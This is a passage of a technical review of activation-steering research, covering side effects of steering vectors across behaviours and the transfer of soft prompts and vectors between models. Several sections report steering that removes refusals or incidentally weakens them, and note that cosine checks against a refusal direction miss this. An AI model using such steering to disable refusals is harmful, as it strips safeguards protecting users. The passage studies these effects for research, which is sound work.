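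If the unevenness comes from the model's response, better-balanced examples will not remove it. The user can still detect it by measuring steerability separately for each letter, label and format. An average would hide it. For example, slopes of 1.5 for B and −0.5 for A average to 0.5, which looks like a weak vector that works.

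## What else changes when one behaviour is steered

Researchers usually look for a steering vector's side effects only after steering, and only in a few hand-picked behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured how 67 behaviours changed.

### The cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours include giving examples, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. The models are Google's Gemma 3, in sizes of 4 and 12 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues took about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the difference in mean activations as the steering vector. They steered only with vectors that reliably changed the target behaviour in the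 intended direction, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They kept the other behaviours in the study as possible side effects.

A behaviour can only change on prompts where it could occur, so the 96 test prompts cover six kinds of situation, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), angry customers, faulty code and questions that may or may not be harmful.

1. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the answers stay fluent.
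2. Generate four answers to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range.
3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores against the strength, then average the slopes over the prompts.

The average slope for vector i and behaviour j is one entry, Mᵢⱼ, of the *cross-effect matrix*. This is the same calculation as steerability, but for every behaviour instead of only the intended one, and with the judge's score in place of a difference in logits. Because some vectors tolerate a wider range of strengths than others, Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width wᵢ of the vector's range:

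Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ · Mᵢⱼ

Δ is the change in score between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering. Adding the vector to an unsteered model should produce about half that change.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The experiment could only detect changes of about 0.10 or more, so the remaining pairs may have smaller side effects. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In the smaller Gemma, the vector for taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, and the one for detecting harmful intent changed 9. The table lists some of the largest effects in that model.

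| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| explaining a policy clearly | taking initiative | +1.09 |
| working towards a solution for a customer | giving examples | +1.04 |
| giving minimal answers | giving examples | −0.92 |
| adding security protections to code | taking initiative | +0.92 |
| using analogies | simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| explaining a policy clearly | punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

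Excessive strength is an unlikely explanation, since the first step excludes strengths that make the text incoherent. Random vectors also changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though that control covered only six combinations and one random seed. A random-vector control is also easy to pass, as it was for Yuan and Vlachos's label vector, so comparison with a vector computed from two arbitrary sets of instructions would be a harder test.

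The scores depend on a model's judgement. A second judge from a different company agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers scored answers for 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, and only four of the behaviours reached the level of agreement with the judge that the researchers had set in advance.

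### From terse to elaborate

Most of the variation in the matrix follows one pattern. Suppose that each vector i has a single number aᵢ, each behaviour j has a single number bⱼ, and every side effect is just their product:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ · bⱼ

With the best-fitting numbers, the formula explains about 64% of the variance in all three models. Taking initiative, giving examples and teaching step by step are at one end of the scale for b, while minimal answers and punchy copy are at the other. A vector with a positive a therefore makes the model's answers more elaborate, and one with a negative a makes them terser. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, where a search for five independent traits mostly found a single axis of "agency".

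Ong and colleagues report several results against the explanation that the vectors only change the length of answers and the judge scores longer answers higher. In answers written without steering, the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explains no more than 10% of the variance, so the judge alone does not produce the dominant pattern seen under steering. They also predicted each side effect from length, by multiplying how much the vector lengthens answers by how strongly the behaviour's score rises with length in ordinary text. These predictions explained 11% to 19% of the variance in the side effects. Adjusting the scores for length did not shrink the dominant pattern.

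However, length is more closely involved than the figure of 19% suggests. The numbers aᵢ, which describe how far each vector pushes the model towards elaboration, correlate at 0.93 or 0.94 with the vector's effect on length. Word count is therefore a good measure of how hard a vector pushes along this axis, but it predicts poorly which behaviours will change as a result.

The pattern could come from the examples. Most of the 67 behaviours add something to an answer, such as a caveat, a question, an example or a next step. Prompts that call for such a behaviour also call for a longer answer than prompts that suppress it, so nearly every vector might also encode a tendency to say more. Or the model itself might link these behaviours, so that steering towards any of them makes it elaborate in general. If the examples are responsible, removing the component the vectors share before steering should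 weaken the pattern.

For 43% to 50% of the individual side effects, one pattern accounts for less than half of the effect. At least 80% of all side effects keep their sign after that pattern is subtracted.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor predictor

The side effects between two behaviours often differ depending on which one is steered. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affects the other, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. These opposite signs do not seem to be due to chance, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, 95% to 100% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

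People often use cosine similarity to guess whether two steering vectors, A and B, will interfere with each other. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, they have to make the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. The same is true of any other measure of similarity.

Steering for one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering for the second decreases the first. As a toy example, suppose an activation holds one number for thoroughness and one for uncertainty. The thorough examples contain some hedging, so their vector is (1, 0.5). The uncertain examples are often brief admissions of ignorance, so their vector is (−0.3, 1). Steering for thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering for uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.3. The cosine between the vectors is 0.17 in either order, which suggests a slight increase both times. The asymmetry here comes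 entirely from the examples, but the model could also produce it, because writing more may bring up more points it is unsure about, and it may stop writing after admitting it is unsure.

Despite this asymmetry, cosine could in principle predict 87% to 91% of the signs among these pairs, because a symmetric measure can still be right in one direction when a pair has opposite signs. A larger problem is that cosine is only loosely related to the side effects. For behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best variant reached 23%, but the best variant for Gemma was different from the best for Qwen, and identifying it requires measuring the side effects.

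Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, as *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. A common safety check measures the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a low value is not evidence that a vector is safe.

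### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues propose a calculation that represents the steered behaviour by a push and the other behaviour by a way of recognising it. The calculation needs 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, whereas measuring the whole matrix took about 128,000 steered answers.

1. Record the activations for the ordinary answers at two layers: the one where the vector will go in, and another four or five layers later. Have the judge score the answers on all 67 behaviours.
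2. For each behaviour j, train a *probe* rⱼ. This is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Fit a *propagation map* W, a matrix that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Pass the steering vector vᵢ through the map, then take the inner product with the probe, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results:

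M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨W vᵢ, rⱼ⟩

In the toy model, later layers add half a unit of length for every unit of politeness, so the map turns the politeness vector (1, 0) into (1, 0.5). The probe for length is (0, 1), so the forecast change in length is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The cosine between the politeness vector and the length vector (0, 1) is 0, so it would not reveal this side effect. When length is steered instead, the map leaves the length vector unchanged, and the probe for politeness, (1, 0), gives a forecast of 0. The method can therefore predict that steering politeness changes length without also predicting the reverse.

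Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. For the 10% of pairs with the largest forecasts, the predicted sign was correct 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was correct 50% to 58% of the time.

However, cosine similarity does nearly as well on this test. The sign was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and none of the three differences from the forecast is distinguishable from zero. The forecast has a clearer lead at ranking all of a vector's side effects, from the largest decrease to the largest increase. Its average rank correlation with the measured order was 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. But repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the order remains unpredicted. The forecast also needs only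 a probe for the second behaviour, not a working steering vector. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67, the forecast's correlation was 0.16 to 0.30.

The forecast is not good at finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained only 18% to 23% of them, although it had the sign right for at least 90% of those. The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour that changes than on the vector, because some behaviours shift under almost any steering. Each behaviour's average sensitivity is therefore a better guide to the largest effects than the forecast is, but measuring it requires a lot of steering.

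Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the true change in the activations, the rank correlation was only 0.27 to 0.45. Refitting the probes to the effects of other steering vectors raised it to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text learns what tends to accompany a behaviour, which may not be what produces it. The study of the 35B model reaches the same conclusion from risk calibration, a trait for which an accurate probe did not provide a useful direction for steering.

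### SteeringSafety: sycophancy, bias, politics and reasoning

Many of the behaviours in Ong's matrix concern style and helpfulness. *SteeringSafety* (2026) uses 18 existing datasets to measure side effects on safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce false statements, to reduce demographic bias, and, as a test of robustness, to remove refusals.

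They compared five methods. Three use the difference between mean activations, and two of these remove the resulting direction from the activations instead of adding a vector. The other two use principal components, the directions along which activations or the differences between them vary most. For each method, they searched for the layer, and where relevant the strength, that worked best on a validation set.

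Their measure of side effects, which they call *entanglement*, is

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

where the average runs over the datasets that do not test the steered behaviour. The table gives the results for two kinds of steering in percentage points, averaged over models and methods.

| Affected area | Steering against false statements | Steering against bias |
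|---|---|---|
| social behaviours | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| commonsense morality | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |

"Social behaviours" covers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), favouring certain brands, posing as human, and trying to keep the user talking. Removing refusals affected these behaviours most, and consistently worsened sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%.

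Squaring the changes hides whether they are good or bad. Excluding political views, where neither direction counts as harm, Siu and colleagues found that harmful changes made up 84% of the total. Squaring also means that random changes add up instead of cancelling. The datasets for social behaviours have about 110 prompts each, while those for reasoning have 448 and 500. If steering flipped a tenth of the answers at random, the score would typically change by about 3 points with 110 prompts and 1.4 with 500. Part of the gap between social behaviours and reasoning in the table could be noise, but noise would not explain the much larger effects of removing refusals.

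The finding that reasoning stayed stable is also fairly narrow, because the questions were multiple choice and the model answered each with a single token. A vector could disrupt a long written argument without this test detecting it.

When Siu and colleagues steered models against bias, they closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and sometimes reduced one kind of bias while increasing another. In Qwen, for example, steering could reduce stereotyping in ambiguous situations but increase agreement with openly toxic statements. They also steered models towards better moral judgement. In Llama, two of the methods improved it but increased both kinds of bias.

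Steering against answers that contradict a given text moved Gemma towards left-leaning statements and Llama towards right-leaning ones. Across the experiments, political shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. However, under steering, about a third of Gemma's answers to the political questions and two thirds of Llama's were not valid choices. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two options, so the shifts reflect which option the model favoured rather than what it wrote.

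The opposite shifts may also be partly due to the sign of the steering strength. The search for the best strength allowed negative values, and for one of the methods based on principal components it chose −3 for Gemma and +1 for Llama. Steering therefore pushed the two models in opposite directions along vectors made from the same examples.

Some side effects come from steering too hard. In most experiments, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusals and false statements worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled.

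### Concise answers seem less expert

Steering a model with written instructions can also have side effects. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve style words, such as "concise", that researchers often put into the instructions of conversational agents. The study used GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and a judge model compared each styled answer with one written without a style instruction. When the models were told to be concise, their answers won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean the instruction made no difference.

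The effects were often asymmetric here too. Telling a model to be expert made its answers seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66%, but telling it to be efficient made them seem less expert, with a win rate below 40%.

There were no contrastive examples, so the instructions could not contain an incidental feature from them. The models may associate conciseness with simple content, or the judge may associate length with expertise. It may also be hard for any writer to sound like an expert in two sentences.

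An experiment with a real steering vector supports the idea that expertise and conciseness conflict. Cho and colleagues told Llama to be concise and added a vector for expertise. The win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but the rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 37%, so the answers were usually less concise than those written with no style instruction. Prompting for both styles gave 71% for expertise and 48% for conciseness, so the conflict also arises without the vector, although the vector did somewhat worse on both. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* similarly finds that no activation steering method consistently beats plain prompting in a comparison covering eleven kinds of side effect.

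### Vector content or links inside the model?

When steering one behaviour also changes another, the cause could be an incidental feature of the vector or a link between the two behaviours inside the model. We can't distinguish these causes by measuring the answers alone, but experiments that vary one of them offer better evidence.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately linked two behaviours through fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model's weights. Steering towards one behaviour then also brought out the other. In Qwen3.5-9B without this fine-tuning, the second behaviour stayed at 0% at every layer and strength tested. This is good evidence that training can create side effects of steering. However, if the steering vector was recomputed after fine-tuning, it could itself contain the second behaviour, and the link might not explain the whole effect.

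Results from Siu and colleagues suggest that side effects can come from the steering vectors themselves. In Llama, two methods reduced invented facts, but one also reduced answers that contradict a given text, while the other made them more common. The model was the same, so a fixed link between the two behaviours cannot explain the difference. However, the methods also act on different layers and tokens, which might matter as much as what the vectors contain.

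Sometimes the examples do not separate two traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots the activations of examples written to show either warmth or sycophancy, and hardly any fall in the region for warmth without sycophancy. The paper attributes this to examples that show both traits despite being designed for one. Making the two vectors perpendicular gives a clearer plot but does not supply the missing examples. Because the plot shows activations rather than the text itself, another explanation is that the model might encode honest warmth as slightly sycophantic. Reading the examples would be a simple way to find out.

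#### Giving in and changing one's mind

In research on sycophancy, a feature of the examples can easily be mistaken for a link between behaviours inside the model. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish giving in when a user merely objects from correcting a mistake when the user supplies evidence. Methods that reduced giving in often reduced justified corrections too. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand objections cut the rate of giving in by 33 percentage points and the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points.

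Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours share internal components. The neurons and attention heads that matter most for one overlap heavily with those for the other, and the cosine similarities between their steering vectors range from 0.40 to 0.84, typically around 0.6.

But each vector is the activations after a reply from the user minus the activations without one. Both vectors therefore contain whatever distinguishes a conversation with a reply from one without. Suppose this shared part has length 1, and each vector also has a part of its own with length 0.8, at right angles to everything else. The cosine between the vectors is then 1/(1 + 0.64), or about 0.61, although the two behaviours have nothing else in common. The search for neurons and heads used the same comparison, so the shared part could also explain the overlap there. Subtracting the activations after a neutral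 reply, such as "Thanks", instead would remove much of the shared part.

The training result is open to a similar objection. If every example rewards the model for keeping its answer, "never change your answer" fits the examples as well as "do not give in without evidence". Ma and colleagues also trained models on a mix of examples that reward keeping an answer and examples that reward changing it. In the three models that had learned to withstand objections, training only on keeping answers caused a trade-off in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With the mix, the model failed to improve on both behaviours in 4 of the 12. Better examples seem to remove much of the problem, and what remains could reflect a real link between the two behaviours.

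The steering results were less clear. After Ma and colleagues removed each vector's overlap with the other, 10 of 36 settings improved justified corrections without making the model give in more often, up from 5. They tested this on a single dataset of multiple-choice questions.

#### Traits that go together in people

Some side effects of steering may come from the traits themselves. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steers personality with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned, often interpretable features. Making a model more agreeable improved its handling of anger but slightly weakened its performance on tasks that call for acting in its own interest. Making it more open helped with creativity and adaptability but made it worse at managing responsibilities. Psychologists have found similar patterns in people, and the paper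 takes the match as a sign that the features capture real traits.

*PERSONA* (2026) finds that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in somewhat similar directions, and suggests that this is because descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention. A model trained on human writing could easily learn this pattern. It is debatable whether the connection is a fault, since a character who becomes very nervous without ever losing concentration might not seem convincingly nervous.

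That explanation works less well for pairs such as false statements and political views. Siu and colleagues suggest *superposition* as a possible cause: a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so unrelated features have to share dimensions, and steering one also changes others. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments measure only behaviour.

#### How much do the later layers add?

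Ong's forecasts show roughly how much of a steering vector's side effects can be predicted from its direction alone. One version applies the probes directly to the vector, as ⟨vᵢ, rⱼ⟩, leaving out the layers in between. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.27 to 0.39 when the propagation map was included to account for those layers. Most of what the method can predict therefore comes from the vector's direction, and including the next few layers adds a little.

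This does not show how much comes from the examples, because the model may also encode the two behaviours in overlapping directions. The map covers only four or five layers and leaves out the 10 to 22 after them. Neither version predicts most of the order.

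## What survives when a prompt or vector is moved to another model

Models change often, so people want to reuse working soft prompts and steering vectors with new models. If a politeness vector also encodes length, both properties, only one, or neither might carry over.

Copying a prompt's or vector's numbers into another model usually does not preserve its effect. Suppose model A stores politeness in the first number of each activation and length in the second, while model B stores them the other way round. Adding the vector (1, 0) then makes A's output more polite but B's output longer. Training does not determine which number holds which feature, so even two models of the same size trained on the same text can differ in this way.

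### Early attempts with text prompts

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, copied soft prompts directly between seven small language models whose embeddings all have 768 numbers. The prompts made a model fill in facts, such as Dante's birthplace. Accuracy was 41% to 48% in the model a prompt came from, but nearly always below 5% in a different model. The only exceptions were four transfers between a model and its *distilled* version, a smaller model trained to imitate it, with accuracy of 12% to 41%. These probably worked because the smaller model's embeddings had started as copies of the larger one's.

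Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores about 27%, so the prompts could have learned this shortcut as well as the facts. Accuracy below 5% after the move suggests that the shortcut did not survive either.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, had already tried converting prompts before moving them to another model. They trained a small two-layer network, called a projector, to turn soft prompts for RoBERTa-large into prompts for the much larger T5-XXL. They trained the projector on one task, then used it to convert prompts for other tasks. The table shows T5-XXL's accuracy with the converted prompts.

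| Prompt | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-2 (film reviews) | SNLI (sentence pairs) | MNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random numbers | 49.7% | 49.0% | 31.9% | 31.8% |
| converted, projector trained on laptop reviews | 82.9% | 89.3% | 33.6% | 32.4% |
| converted, projector trained on MNLI | 49.7% | 48.8% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| trained in T5-XXL itself | 96.5% | 97.4% | 93.4% | 90.5% |

A projector works for tasks like the one it was trained on, but for other tasks its output is no better than random numbers. Even where it works, it may carry over less of the original prompt than the results suggest. A projector trained to make T5 good at laptop reviews might produce much the same sentiment prompt whatever prompt it is given. That prompt would also work on film reviews, because soft prompts often carry over between tasks of the same type within one model, and it would fail on sentence-pair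 tasks. Feeding the projector random numbers, or a prompt for the wrong task, would show how much of the result comes from the original prompt.

Su and colleagues also found that the share of neurons two prompts both activate predicted transfer better than the distance between their embeddings did. This fits with prompt waywardness, where you can tell little about what a prompt does from its position in embedding space.

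### A soft prompt learned from ten images

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is the most detailed recent study of what a soft prompt contains and how it transfers. The task is to find objects in unusual images, such as aerial photographs, medical scans and pictures of industrial defects, using 20 datasets with only ten labelled training images each. The frozen model, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives an image, then one to three trained embeddings, then the names of the objects to find.

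The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds more of the objects and draws their boxes more accurately. It averaged 10.8 without a soft prompt and 14.2 with one. Fine-tuning 175 million weights also reached 14.2, but it lowered the model's score on a separate test of questions about images by 35%. The soft prompt avoids this drop because the user can leave it out when asking about something else.

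Each trained embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for a single space. On a subset of nine datasets, this averaged 12.4, compared with 9.0 when the embeddings started from the objects' names. The researchers think a meaningful starting word changes the prompt before training begins, and training then has to undo the change.

#### The rest of the prompt affects what the embeddings learn

The researchers looked up the trained embeddings' nearest neighbours among words and image patches, the small squares into which the model divides a picture, to see what the embeddings had learned. When the query left out the object's name, the nearest patches showed the object. When the name was present, as in normal use, the embeddings no longer resembled the object, and the researchers conclude that they act as general instructions for detection. The evidence that the embeddings stand in for a missing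 name is fairly direct, but the evidence that they act as general instructions is weaker because it rests mostly on what they did not resemble.

The same ten images can therefore produce quite different content depending on the words around the soft prompt. Similarly, the caption in textual inversion affects what a pseudo-word encodes.

In both cases the nearest words stayed close to the space where the embeddings started. The researchers also replaced each trained embedding with its nearest word. The resulting prompts beat the no-prompt score on six of eight datasets, but kept only about a third of the soft prompt's gain on those six. The main text overstates this result by describing it as most of the adaptation.

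#### Describing the prompt in its context

Direct questions mostly led the model back to the space character, so the researchers had it describe the objects in each training image while the soft prompt was present, then condense the descriptions into one written instruction. These instructions scored 12.5 when used without the soft prompt, but instructions produced the same way with no soft prompt at any stage scored 12.2. The soft prompt improved the written instruction on ten datasets and worsened it on the other ten, so very little of its content seems to have reached the text.

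A smaller arithmetic experiment shows the role of context more clearly. The researchers trained four soft prompts, of ten embeddings each, to make a model with 2 billion weights add or multiply the numbers that followed, without written instructions. When they asked the model about a soft prompt on its own, it produced scraps of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. For both tasks, all the embeddings, 40 in total, had the same nearest vocabulary item, a rare musical symbol.

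When a list of numbers followed the soft prompt, as in training, the model could often describe the task. For the numbers 53 and 93, it produced "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" with an addition prompt and "Multiply 53 by 93." with a multiplication prompt. The questions put to the model differed slightly, but the numbers were the same, so the difference probably came from the soft prompts. Soft prompts that performed well were not always described correctly. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the right answer 96% of the time, but the model misdescribed it as a request to continue a sequence more often than it did any other prompt.

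When someone inspects a soft prompt by asking a model about it, a meaningless answer may only mean that the question left out the context in which the prompt works.

#### Loading the prompts into a newer model

The researchers then loaded the trained prompts, unchanged, into Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same company. The average score rose from 9.9 without a prompt to 10.7 with one. In the original model, the same prompts scored 14.7. (This is higher than 14.2 because the researchers had chosen the position of the embeddings for each dataset by looking at the test results.)

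The gain of 0.8 points is an average of much larger changes in both directions. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 on the other 7. If a moved prompt were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, 13 or more gains out of 20 would still occur about 13% of the time.

The figures are also inconsistent. A second table lists the same transfers by dataset, but its average is 11.6 instead of 10.7. Scores for industrial images fell the most in the first set of figures, from 4.3 to 1.3, but they average about 4.6 in the second, slightly above the score without a prompt. So it is hard to say which kinds of images the transfer helps.

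The raw embeddings transferred better than the written instructions, although words mean roughly the same thing in both models. The embeddings won on 18 of 20 datasets and averaged 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the instructions. But this is not a strong result, because the instructions also did worse than the plain object names, which scored 9.9, even though the researchers used the better of two versions of the instructions for each dataset.

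It is unclear why the raw embeddings transferred at all. The researchers believe the embeddings carry some model-independent information about the type of image. The two models also belong to the same family, so they may have similar embeddings, like a distilled model and its teacher. Or the soft prompts might correct more general errors. In sample images, the original model often drew too many boxes or repeated one label, and a prompt that only reduced these errors would raise the score of any model that makes them. Testing each moved prompt on a dataset it wasn't trained for would help distinguish these explanations.

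#### How much depends on the training run

The transfer experiment used one trained prompt per dataset, and another training run could have produced a rather different one. When the researchers repeated the training with two more random seeds on a subset of the datasets, the standard deviation between runs averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. On pictures of lacrosse games, the three runs scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2, while the model without a soft prompt scored 14.2. Evaluating the same prompt again gave almost the same score, so the variation comes from training.

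The spread between fine-tuning runs was 7.9 times smaller on average, although one dataset with a ratio of 37 accounts for more than half of that average.

The researchers also trained new soft prompts for an unrelated model, Gemma-4-12B. They held back some of each dataset's training images and used them to choose the settings. The chosen settings gained an average of 11.0 points on those images but only 0.8 on the test images. So a small check on a new model can be badly misleading, even when people retrain a prompt instead of moving it.

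#### A robot that already knew how to open drawers

A soft prompt that helps a weak model may harm a competent one. In one study, researchers trained soft prompts for π0.5, a model that controls a robot, on ten demonstrations of each of three kitchen tasks. The robot had succeeded 5.0% of the time on each of two tasks, and the soft prompts raised this to 23.3% and 31.7%. On the third task, opening a drawer, the soft prompt lowered the success rate from 30.0% to 21.7%.

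The proposed explanation for the drop is that a soft prompt changes the input in the same way every time, so it replaced a working behaviour with an imitation of ten demonstrations. The drop was only 5 trials out of 60, which could be chance. A shorter training run supports the explanation better, because success rose to 45.0% when the researchers stopped after 750 of the 2,000 steps. The full training therefore seems to have gone too far.

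A prompt trained to fix a weakness in one model could make a better model perform worse. The move to Qwen3.5-9B did not test this, because without a soft prompt that model scored slightly lower than the older one.

### How a linear map carries a steering vector

For steering vectors, researchers usually fit a conversion between the two models that has nothing to do with the concept. They run the same texts through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and look for a matrix M and a constant b that predict one from the other:

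h_new ≈ M h_old + b

They choose M and b to make the average squared error as small as possible. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels:

(M h₊ + b) − (M h₋ + b) = M (h₊ − h₋) = M v

The user then adds αMv to the new model's activations. In the toy case where model B stores politeness and length in the opposite order, M swaps the two numbers, so the politeness vector (1, 0) correctly becomes (0, 1).

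This procedure does not separate the intended concept from the rest of the vector. If v is the sum of a concept c and an incidental feature i, then Mv = Mc + Mi. The vector (1, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1), which in model B again represents politeness with half as much length.

Moving a vector to another model can even add something new to it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) gives the formula Mv + b for moving a steering vector v from a small model to a larger one. The formula keeps the constant b, which adds the same direction to every vector, whatever its concept.

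In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models by matching the output directions that each uses to compute the logits of 100,000 tokens. This didn't require running any text through the models. They then used the map to move steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to the one with 8 billion. In most cases the moved vectors had similar effects to the larger model's own vectors.

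The tests were two-option questions, the same format as the examples used to build the vectors. Lee and colleagues shuffled the options, so any bias towards one letter would roughly cancel out in the averages. The results therefore suggest that some of each concept transferred. But a letter bias may well have transferred too, because the map matches tokens and should be best at transferring content like a push towards the token "B".

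The words nearest to the vectors hint at other extra content. For the vector about immediate rewards in the largest of these models, they included "simpler", "shorter" and "smaller". After the move to the 3-billion-parameter model, they included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". "Immediate" fits the concept, but "simpler", which appeared both before and after the move, might reflect an incidental feature of the examples.

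### Languages, formats and sentence structure

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. The name *model stitching* comes from a related use of such maps, connecting the early layers of one model to the later layers of another.

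One study tested steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. Each vector is the mean activation on text in the target language minus the mean activation on English text. The table shows how many answers were in the target language for some of the 20 languages tested.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
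|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vectors transferred better for languages that are more common in web text, which Chen and colleagues used to fit the maps. This is probably because a least-squares fit is most accurate for features that vary a lot in the fitting text. If Czech hardly occurs there, a map that handles Czech badly has almost the same average error as one that handles it well.

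Mapping a prompt or vector to another model could change the balance between its intended concept and its incidental features. Differences in length, punctuation and common phrasing occur throughout web text, so the map may preserve them accurately even when it loses most of a rare concept.

The 9B model answered in French only 9% of the time with its own vector, but 69% of the time with the smaller model's vector. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. So the 9B model could answer in these languages, and something was wrong with its own vectors or with how the experiment applied them. Perhaps its vectors contained something disruptive that the smaller model's vectors lacked. A model's own vector is therefore not always the best standard for judging one from another model.

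Vectors for following instructions about answer format transferred less well. A moved vector never beat the model's own, and vectors from the smaller model generally had weak effects. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format is the cause. They computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, just after special markers that separate the speakers' turns, and the web text used to train the maps contained no such markers. Some of the vectors were also computed from only about ten pairs of examples. The weak transfer therefore does not show that the two models encode answer formats differently.

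A third experiment compared how well sparse autoencoder features for sentence structure and for meaning transfer between models. A language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their content, for example from "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" to "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that were active on every version counted as structural, and all others as semantic. To measure transfer, Chen and colleagues checked whether a feature contributed to next-token predictions in the same places in both models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

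If this holds for steering vectors, an incidental feature such as using lists may survive a move to another model more reliably than the intended concept. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured correlations for individual features and moved no steering vectors. The weak results for format instructions are some evidence against this, although the missing chat markers could explain them.

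### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They fitted the maps between models on Wikipedia sentences and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They also moved probes, which detect a concept instead of changing it.

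A probe needs the map in the opposite direction. It computes a score w · h_old from the old model's activations. To use it on the new model, one first predicts the old activation as N h_new, where N is the map from new to old (a constant only shifts all the scores equally):

w · (N h_new) = (Nᵀ w) · h_new

The moved probe is therefore Nᵀw, whereas the moved steering vector is Mv.

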